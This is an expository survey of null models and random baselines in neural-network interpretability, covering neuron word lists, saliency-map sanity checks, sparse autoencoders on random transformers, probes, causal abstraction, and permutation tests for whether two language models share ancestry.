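The pattern across layers is evidence too. The same unembedding applies to every layer, so clusters in it couldn't by themselves make the pattern change with depth. In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starts, neurons that promote tokens became more common after about the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress tokens predominated at the very end.

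Word lists can also miss neurons that matter. One neuron in the last block of GPT-2 Medium had some of the largest weights in the model, but its effect varied less from one logit to another than any other neuron's, so its top words would be almost arbitrary. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalization shrank all the logits and the model's predictions became much less certain. Twenty randomly chosen neurons from the last two blocks had no comparable effect.

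The same study also counted universal neurons, meaning those with a counterpart in another model that is active on the same inputs. For each neuron in one model, the researchers searched four others for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. With 98,304 candidates per model, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search on random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, an approximate rotation, and subtracted the best correlation found there. The excess correlation was above 0.5 for 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) in GPT-2 Medium and for about 4% of neurons in GPT-2 Small.

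This baseline properly accounts for chance matches, because it also takes the best match from a large pool. Comparison with it shows that individual neurons match across models better than mixtures of neurons do. A neuron that is active on only one word exceeds this baseline fairly easily, since a mixture of thousands of neurons can hardly reproduce its activity.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly increases the loss. But Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons tend to have large weights, so a fair control would remove other neurons with equally large weights.

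### Choosing the best of many

Researchers usually publish the most striking word lists they find. The attention heads of GPT-2 Medium have 64 singular vectors each, which makes 24,576 vectors and, at two lists per vector, 49,152 lists. If one random list in a thousand looked convincing, about 49 would look convincing by chance. Researchers therefore need to report how many lists they looked at and, as with kurtosis, compare their examples with the best of equally many random directions.

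The problem gets worse when a researcher also tries many descriptions of each direction. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much this matters for single weights. They studied two models trained so that about 98–99% of their weights are zero, and two ordinary (dense) models. They set one nonzero weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. For one weight in a model trained on Python code, the best rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

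A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule held recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. It also had to apply to at most half of the text. The table shows how many weights had a passing rule. For the last column, the rule's average score over ten new samples had to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
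|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, about one in eight Pythia weights seemed to have a simple meaning that could be stated as a rule. Almost none of these rules passed the strictest test, while a substantial share of the sparse models' rules did. This is partly because removing one weight from a dense model has so little effect that the scores are mostly noise, so a dense weight could have a clear role that this method can't detect.

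The comparison here is with new text and dense models, not with random weights. Testing on new text exposes rules that fitted by luck, but it doesn't show that a rule is specific to one weight. Many weights might matter most on the same difficult tokens, for example. Testing each weight against rules written for other weights, again keeping the best of 100, would show how often that happens.

### Testing what a label predicts

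A correct label for a direction should predict what happens when someone changes that direction. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Concepts* on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The shared space let them describe the singular vectors of CLIP's attention heads with phrases such as "red telephone" or "winter in valley".

Their procedure picks phrases that add up to something close to the singular vector. It also favours phrases similar to those already picked, so part of the coherence comes from the selection rule. The coherence ratings compare different ways of choosing phrases for the same vectors, so measuring the rule's contribution would require applying it to random vectors.

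The editing experiment is better evidence. In the Waterbirds dataset, many birds appear against the wrong background, such as a water bird on land, and CLIP often relies on the background. Gentile and colleagues removed the singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds. As a control, they removed the same number of singular vectors at random, five times.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
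|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Background vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random removals may have disturbed the network by a different amount, but this matters little here because the labelled removals improved accuracy, which a bigger disturbance wouldn't usually do. The phrases must carry real information about what the vectors do, at least as a group. A second experiment strengthened vectors related to a task and weakened the others. This improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets, while random rescaling slightly reduced it on all three.

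It is easy to choose a random baseline that doesn't test the claim of interest. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) automatically labelled singular vectors in Llama 3.2-1B and scored how well each label predicted which texts activate the vector. Many labels scored above 0.9, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. This shows that the labels predict better than guessing, but not that singular vectors score higher than other directions. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the same labelling method gives plausible explanations for random features.

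In one attention head, a pair of directions seemed to link "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and ablating the pair by setting its singular value to zero weakened that link. However, an attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of directions, so deleting any pair that contributes a lot to a score will lower it. A holiday label for the pair would have more support if the deletion also weakened links between other holiday words but didn't affect links between unrelated words.

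### Asking a language model to read the weights

Some researchers now give the raw weights to a language model instead of using word lists. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of small image classifiers as plain text and asked it, without tools, what the networks had been trained on. Claude correctly identified a CIFAR-10 network's training data with 90% confidence.

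Ahmed then shuffled the weights within each of the network's 22 arrays and asked Claude again. Claude still answered CIFAR-10, but with 45% confidence, and said it relied partly on how common that dataset is. It correctly reported that the weights lacked the split between vehicles and animals found in a trained CIFAR-10 network. But it didn't notice the scrambling, and it still described the weights as evidence of natural colour images because of differences between colour channels. These were large in 2 of the 16 filters, compared with 3 of 16 in the trained network.

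The shuffle keeps the network's shape, and an input of 32 by 32 pixels with ten outputs already suggests CIFAR-10. The correct answer for the trained network is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Claude read meaning from the weights. Shape can't explain everything, because Claude said that networks of the same shape were trained on handwritten digits when they were trained on handwritten Japanese characters.

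A second control kept the weights meaningful and changed only the order of the outputs. Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to positions that normally belong to animals, which left the network just as accurate. Claude found the group in its new positions, but it named the classes according to the usual CIFAR-10 order and was wrong about all nine pairs it interpreted. It mistook the car and truck outputs for deer and horse. Claude could evidently detect a pattern in the weights, but it relied on memory to interpret it.

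The same thing happened with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude said, with 70% confidence, that the network had been trained on photographs of animals. It labelled the output for trees "frog" because a feature it read as dark green favoured that output. Most of these tests were single runs, and Claude did all the arithmetic without a calculator or code, so it might do better with tools.

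## Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

In Ahmed's test, the network's shape was enough to suggest the right dataset even when the weights were scrambled. Architecture and inputs can make other interpretability methods look successful too, so researchers run these methods on untrained networks as a comparison.

The best-known early example concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones block by block, from the output down to the input. After each step, they made a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original map.

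The simplest saliency map shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the score of a class and x is the value of a pixel. It measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the score. The other methods in the table modify this gradient.

| Method | How it uses the gradient | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows it directly | Large change |
| GradCAM | Takes it at the last convolutional layer | Large change |
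| Gradient × input | Multiplies it by the pixel values | Outline remains, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Averages it over faded copies of the picture, then multiplies by the pixel values | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Drops negative values on the way back through the network | Almost none |

For a picture of a bird, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same saliency map with random weights as with trained ones. Someone using the method to look for a fault in the classifier would see nearly the same map with or without the fault.

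The two methods that multiply by the pixel values are harder to judge by eye, because the bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. We can see why in a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, Σwᵢxᵢ. Its gradient is the list of weights, which looks like noise when the weights are random. Multiplying each weight by its pixel gives zero wherever the picture is black, so a white digit on a black background stays visible whatever the weights are.

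Convolutional layers add structure of their own. They apply the same small filter at every position and set negative results to zero. In a one-layer example with a 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine results around it were positive. That pattern is constant across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient shows the picture's edges even when the filter is random.

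Adebayo and colleagues used a second control, in which the network trains but has nothing general to learn. They shuffled the training labels, trained networks to memorize more than 95% of them, and made saliency maps for new pictures. Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the shape of each digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

### Why passing the test is not enough

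A method can pass the randomization test and still be useless. Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that random noise passes it easily. Researchers often compare the maps from the trained and randomized networks with a similarity score called SSIM, which depends on how the maps vary together. Two maps of independent noise don't vary together, so their score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which probably helps them pass.

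Binder and colleagues also tested the maps more directly by replacing patches of each picture with blurred ones and checking how well each map predicted the effect on the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had done worst in the randomization test.

The two results are compatible because the blurring test measures whether a map marks pixels that matter, while the randomization test measures whether the map depends on this particular network. A map of edges could mark the important pixels without depending on the weights at all, since edges often outline the object that a classifier responds to.

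Their other objection concerns the order of randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can, whether trained or random, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues saw this when they randomized only the upper layers of VGG-16. In ResNet-34, where skip connections carry information past each layer, randomizing a single layer left the class scores correlated with the original ones. The maps should therefore stay somewhat similar when part of the network is intact. But that doesn't justify guided backpropagation's results, because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

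The result can also depend on how the comparison is done. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients passed once the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, and other work in which the same method did well on one task and badly on another. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even naive methods should meet. This requirement is reasonable when all the weights are random, but ranking methods by how much their maps change would favor methods with noisy maps.

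### Three kinds of untrained network

For a language model, researchers have to decide how much of the trained model the random model should keep. A model at its original initialization keeps only the architecture and the starting weights. Training usually changes the magnitude of the weights, so a difference from this baseline may come from that change rather than from anything in the training text.

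A second option is to redraw each weight from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of its trained matrix. This matches the overall scale of each matrix but not its heavy tails, which shuffling the weights would preserve. A third option does the same but keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices, so it tests only what the blocks between them have learned.

Scale matters because each block adds its output to the residual stream. If training triples a block's output weights, the block's output becomes three times as large relative to the embeddings. The activations in later layers then differ from those in the untrained network, even if the block's weights are otherwise random.

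The activations of all these networks have structure. Each token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, even if that embedding is random. Random embeddings in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If there are 50,000 other tokens, a token's embedding usually has a cosine below 0.1 with all of them. Measuring the first layer's input along one token's direction therefore shows exactly where that token occurs. The residual stream carries the embeddings past every block, so much of this information can reach the last layer.

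### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Consistent embeddings may be enough to give a random network readable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on all three kinds of untrained version. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every embedding, so that a token never had the same vector twice.

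The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used a language model to describe each one from passages where it was active. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and had it use the description to classify whether the marks were on the tokens where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations showed a similar pattern. The networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more closely than networks at their original initialization did. Heap and colleagues think this is because the redrawn weights have the right scale.

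In random versions of Pythia-6.9b, for example, some features tracked a token regardless of its meaning. At initialization, one feature was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In a network with redrawn blocks, another was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The trained model had features like this too, including one for "Security" in its first layer.

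To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activity spreads over tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

Entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and log 8 for a feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so their features still activated mostly on single tokens even in late layers.

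The noise control had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of learning. The control's features were spread over many tokens with no pattern for a description to capture. The trained Pythia-6.9b differed in having some features with both high entropy and a good description. In the random versions, descriptions generally got worse as entropy rose.

A more direct test would use words with several meanings. A feature that is active for "trainers" when it means tennis coaches, but not when it means shoes, can't depend on the token alone.

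Heap and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of small models such as Pythia-70m, but the gap between trained and random networks was narrower in larger models. Model size may therefore explain why the two studies disagree.

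One reason could be that the dictionaries grew with the models, from about 33,000 features for the smallest model to 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries have room for a separate feature for each token. This probably isn't the full explanation, since changing the dictionary size eightfold for Pythia-160m didn't change the ranking of the variants.

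The comparison also depends on the type of data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A concept such as a knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so it can't be identified from any single input token. Random networks do best when the concepts people look for can be read almost directly from the input.

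Heap and colleagues suggest two ways a random network could end up with sparse features. It could preserve sparse features already in its input. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list with few nonzero entries and D holds a direction for each entry, then multiplying by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. The network could also create sparsity. After passing through a random two-layer network, Gaussian noise was almost as easy to reconstruct from a few features as truly sparse data. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

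### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

The same comparison can test an autoencoder's own training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction.

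The first experiment used artificial data whose true directions were known. Each data point was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, TopK, which allows the same number of active features for every data point, found 99.9%.

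In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the others only 7–9%. Explained variance therefore did not show which design recovered the most.

The low recovery rates are less alarming than they seem, because the autoencoders mostly found the common directions. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of directions account for more than half of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The data also had unusually many directions active at once, one for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the main autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real language model.

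The researchers trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. One baseline froze the decoder at random directions, and another froze the encoder. A third let each decoder direction change as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for the BatchTopK design.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
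|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability measures how accurately a language model predicts which passages activate a feature, given the feature's description. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession or the sentiment of a review. Editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it predicts people in Paris speak.

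Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match the trained autoencoder, but across two language models and several autoencoder designs, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Their summary gives the baselines 0.87 for interpretability (0.88 in the table) against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the decoder that stays near its random start, so no single baseline achieved both.

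Even so, the gaps are small. Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so the frozen decoder achieved about 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by accident.

Both decoder baselines are only partly random, because their encoders are fully trained. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what the interpretability and probing scores measure. A high score for these baselines therefore shows that the decoder's directions hardly matter for these measures, not that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the better control for interpretability, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

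A decoder kept near its random start can also still learn a great deal about its target directions. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, while chance cosines in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has essentially no chance of lying within the allowed range of any feature, and infer that this baseline can't have learned meaningful directions. But a feature can move much closer to a true direction that lies outside its range. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of about 0.3 with a perpendicular direction, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The result is therefore fairly robust, though even this stricter baseline isn't fully random.

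The null value for the editing score is about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing would achieve only the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. In layer 19, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51, so their similar scores show only that none of them could edit the model.

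Testing features one at a time could miss what a sparse autoencoder has learned if its features work in groups, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran the probing test with the best five features together. The trained autoencoder scored 0.85 in layer 12, and the best baseline scored 0.80. They also argue that researchers usually label and edit features individually, so a dictionary whose features made sense only in groups would undermine the main use of the method.

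The frozen baselines show what training the autoencoder adds, and the random transformers of Heap and colleagues show what training the language model adds, so a good score against one baseline is no evidence about the other. In the frozen-baseline experiments, Gemma had learned from text in every condition, so even a random direction in its activations could pick up something meaningful.

### Probes on random networks

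A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but that information may already have been in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained language models with probes on 100 randomized versions of each model.

| Property | What the random versions keep | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against random versions |
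|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Architecture | Better in every layer | Not significantly better in any layer |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Architecture | Better in every layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Location of places (Pythia-160m) | Architecture and trained embeddings | Much better | Clearly better in the last layers |

Sentiment is easy to find in a random network because the study averaged activations over each sentence. Averaging random embeddings gives a scrambled but consistent record of the words in the sentence. If "awful" is common in negative reviews, a probe can learn the direction that "awful" happens to have.

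This result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Its advantage over the random versions grew in later layers, and a test with more than the 1,000 sentences used here might have detected it. A fairer test of what the layers compute would use a task that individual words can't solve, such as telling "not bad, just long" from "not long, just bad", which contain the same words and so have the same average word embedding.

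Parts of speech depend more on context, but many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. A random network preserves the word's identity, and with it much of the information about its part of speech. The middle layers of trained BERT added some information beyond this, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

In the geography experiment, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the researchers randomized only the blocks and kept Pythia's trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random blocks, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layer.

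The choice of null model affects the conclusion here more than in the other two experiments. Pythia's embeddings started out random, so at least some of that 45% comes from training. The null model keeps the trained embeddings, so the baseline includes this learned geography and the comparison measures only what the blocks add. Measuring how much geography the whole model learned would require randomizing the embeddings too. Some location information would probably remain even then, because places in the same region often share parts of their names, such as "San".

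### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Probes can find information that a network never uses, so some researchers test whether the network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, a sentence might say that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone. A simple algorithm for naming the recipient stores whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then picks the other person. If a language model works this way, replacing its stored value with the value from a sentence where the giver was mentioned first should change its answer from Juana to Kristi.

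Causal abstraction tests whether a model follows an algorithm by replacing one of the algorithm's values in the model's activations and checking whether the model then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The researcher doesn't know where the model stores the value, so an optimizer searches for an invertible function, the alignment map, that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers with the value in a known place. After the replacement, the inverse function turns the list back into activations. The share of replacements that give the predicted answer is called the interchange accuracy.

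*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the alignment map, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the algorithm's answer itself and set the activations so that the network outputs that answer.

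The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover most random networks. It also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that an optimizer could find one from limited data. The experiments address both points by including networks that can't do the task and measuring accuracy on new examples.

In one experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. The most flexible maps reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on a random network, where guessing would give about 50%. When the task was to name the recipient, flexible maps reached 100% on random Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was lower on the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which had never learned the task. A perfect score from such a map is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

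When Sutter and colleagues instead restricted the maps to rotations and reflections of the activations of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, interchange accuracy rose along with the model's ability to do the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient.

The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tested such a restricted method on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The hypothesized algorithm checks for a negation, compares the meanings of two key words, and reverses the result if it found a negation. The alignment map was a rotation of the activations in layer 9. The table shows the results of progressively randomizing BERT from the output downwards.

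| Random parts of BERT | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.339 |

The method depends on learned weights, especially those in layer 9 and above. In a separate test with newly initialized BERT models, accuracy was between 0.36 and 0.39. The post treats 0.5 as chance and counts these lower scores as a clear pass.

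But the random networks may have been too easy to beat. Their F1 score (which combines two kinds of error) on the original task was 0.333. When two answers are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average F1 of 0.333. If the random networks also gave nearly constant answers during the replacements, no rotation could have made them follow the algorithm, however flexible the method was. A better null model would be a random network with a newly trained classifier on top, so that it could give either answer.

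The author also tried to fit wrong algorithms to the trained BERT, using shuffled answers in one test and random variables in the other. Interchange accuracy was about 0.5 in both, which was inevitable on new examples because no method can predict random answers. The training loss is more informative. It remained about nine times as high with shuffled answers as with the correct algorithm, so the rotation couldn't just memorize the shuffled answers. The author suggests testing plausible but wrong algorithms next, to see whether the method can distinguish between serious candidates.

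Restricting the map doesn't rule out misleading results either. According to the post, the researchers who introduced the method found that interchange accuracy on a random network rose to 0.64 when they made the network very wide. The restriction also assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, so the method could miss an algorithm stored in another way. A researcher who allows more flexible maps to avoid this problem should fit the same kind of map to random networks and report the accuracy for both the trained and random networks.

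## Comparing many trained networks with one another

A comparison with random networks shows what training added to one network, but not whether another training run would add the same thing. To test this, researchers retrain the architecture from new random initializations. A structure that appears in every run is not specific to one initialization.

Structure that recurs across networks may still have nothing to do with the data. Almost any set of standard language models trained with Adam would share high kurtosis in the residual stream, largely because of the optimizer. Tracing a structure to the data requires comparing runs that differ only in their data. The runs also have to be independent. A hundred fine-tuned copies of one model all inherit whatever structure arose in it by chance, so finding the same structure in each of them is little more evidence than finding it once.

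### Hidden units can change places

Suppose each hidden unit's input weights form a row of one matrix and its output weights form the matching column of the next. If we swap two rows of the first matrix and the matching two columns of the second, every unit keeps its own input and output weights, so the network computes exactly the same function. This is called permutation symmetry. Three hidden units can be ordered in six ways. For the 11,008 hidden units in each MLP of Llama 2 7B, the number of possible orders has nearly 40,000 digits.

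The order of a network's hidden units depends on its random initialization, so two independent training runs could learn identical units and still produce weight matrices that look unrelated when compared position by position. Studies of universal neurons therefore have to search the other model for each neuron's counterpart.

### A test of shared ancestry

Permutation symmetry also provides a null model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use it to test whether two models started from independent random weights. They count models with separate random starts as independent even if they trained on the same text or one learned to imitate the other's outputs, but they don't count a fine-tuned model as independent of the model it came from.

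The basic test puts the first model's hidden units in a random order, measures how similar the result is to the second model, and repeats this T times. The p-value comes from the rank of the real similarity among the reordered copies. (The algorithm as printed would return zero when the real pair beats every copy, but the reported p-values are consistent with the correct formula, which adds 1.)

Two assumptions make the p-value exact:

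- The initialization treats all hidden units alike, so every order of the starting weights is equally likely.
- Training treats them alike too, so reordering the units before training gives the same network as reordering them afterwards.

Under these assumptions, training was as likely to produce any of the reordered copies as the real model. Plain gradient descent and Adam both qualify. Adam is sensitive to rotations of the axes, but it applies the same rule to every weight, so the order of the axes makes no difference. The second assumption fails if the learning rate depends on a unit's position, or if dropout uses a fixed list of units to switch off. However, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the result for random training that covers this kind of dropout.

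Only the first model has to meet these conditions, so a developer can test someone else's model without trusting whoever made it. But two independent models might appear related if a compression tool had sorted the units of both by size.

With 99 reordered copies the p-value can't go below 0.01. A faster version gets around this limit:

1. Take the up-projection matrix from the same block of both models. Each row holds the input weights of one hidden unit.
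2. Compute the cosine between every row of one matrix and every row of the other.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Compute the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner.
5. Convert r to a p-value using t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)), which approximately follows a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.
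6. Combine the p-values of all L blocks by Fisher's method, which compares −2Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

In a model and its fine-tuned version, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, so the correlation r between the positions of paired units is close to 1. In independent models, every pairing is equally likely, whatever the models have learned, and r has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0095 for 11,008 units. If only 5% of the units kept their positions, r would be around 0.05, about five standard deviations above zero.

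Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and they are independent here because the units in each block can be permuted without affecting the other blocks. The method also detects weak evidence spread over many layers. For example, 32 blocks with a p-value of 0.2 each give a combined p-value of about 0.0015.

### Results on real models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. The table shows some comparisons with Llama 2 7B. The distance test uses the basic method with 99 reordered copies, and the other two tests use the faster method, one on weights and the other on activations.

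| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Distance | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is a demanding case because it was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was itself fine-tuned from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues put the total training between Llama 2 and Llemma at 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own training. The weight test also showed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the company Mistral, is not independent of Llama 2 70B. Two other models of the same shape had p-values above 0.5.

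The distance results show how much the null model matters. Earlier work had rejected the distance between weights as a sign of ancestry because some related pairs are farther apart than some unrelated ones. Ranking the same distance against reordered copies gives each pair its own baseline, and the resulting statistic separated related pairs from unrelated ones. Comparing the models' predictions worked less well. Code Llama is derived from Llama 2, but its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than do those of Llama 1 and Amber, which are unrelated to Llama 2.

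To check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. At four checkpoints, up to 18 billion training tokens, the weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82. A shared architecture, optimizer and dataset did not make the units line up by position.

However, a high p-value is not evidence of independence, because anyone who fine-tunes a model can then shuffle its hidden units to hide its origin from these tests.

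### When someone has shuffled the units

To catch such cases, Zhu and colleagues use two matrices in a Llama-style MLP, the gate projection and the up projection, which each have one row per hidden unit. They pair the units of the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then correlate the two pairings. Shuffling the units moves each unit's two rows together, so the pairings still agree if the models are related.

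This version is not guaranteed to give valid p-values. Across 141 independent pairs, its values were spread almost evenly, as p-values should be, but the 21 models come from six separate training runs, so there are only 15 different combinations of runs. For the two models trained on the same data, the value fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 over the four checkpoints. The smallest of four valid p-values would be that low about 10% of the time, so the fall may be due to chance. But if two models develop some of the same neurons, both pairings will tend to match them, which would lower the value without any shared ancestry. Testing later checkpoints would help show which explanation is right.

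The test can also respond to what a layer computes. Zhu and colleagues replaced each MLP layer of Vicuna in turn with a new one of twice the width, which they trained from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs. The test still linked the new layers to Llama 2, which is useful against someone trying to disguise a stolen model. But by the definition behind the exact test, a layer trained from new random weights is independent of the layer it was trained to reproduce. A low value from this test can therefore mean shared function instead of shared starting weights.

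### The universal subspace claim

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report that when networks share an architecture, most of the variation in each layer's weights lies along the same few directions, even if the networks were trained for very different tasks. On their project page, they suggest that "architecture dictates geometry more than data does".

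Their collections include about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models, 50 Llama 3 8B models and 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. A LoRA adapter keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Fine-tuning changes only B and A.

For each layer, they stack the matrices from all the models, subtract a mean and compute singular vectors. In the simplest version, this is principal component analysis (PCA) with every row of every matrix as a data point. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. In both the vision transformers and the adapters, the top 16 directions accounted for most of the variance.

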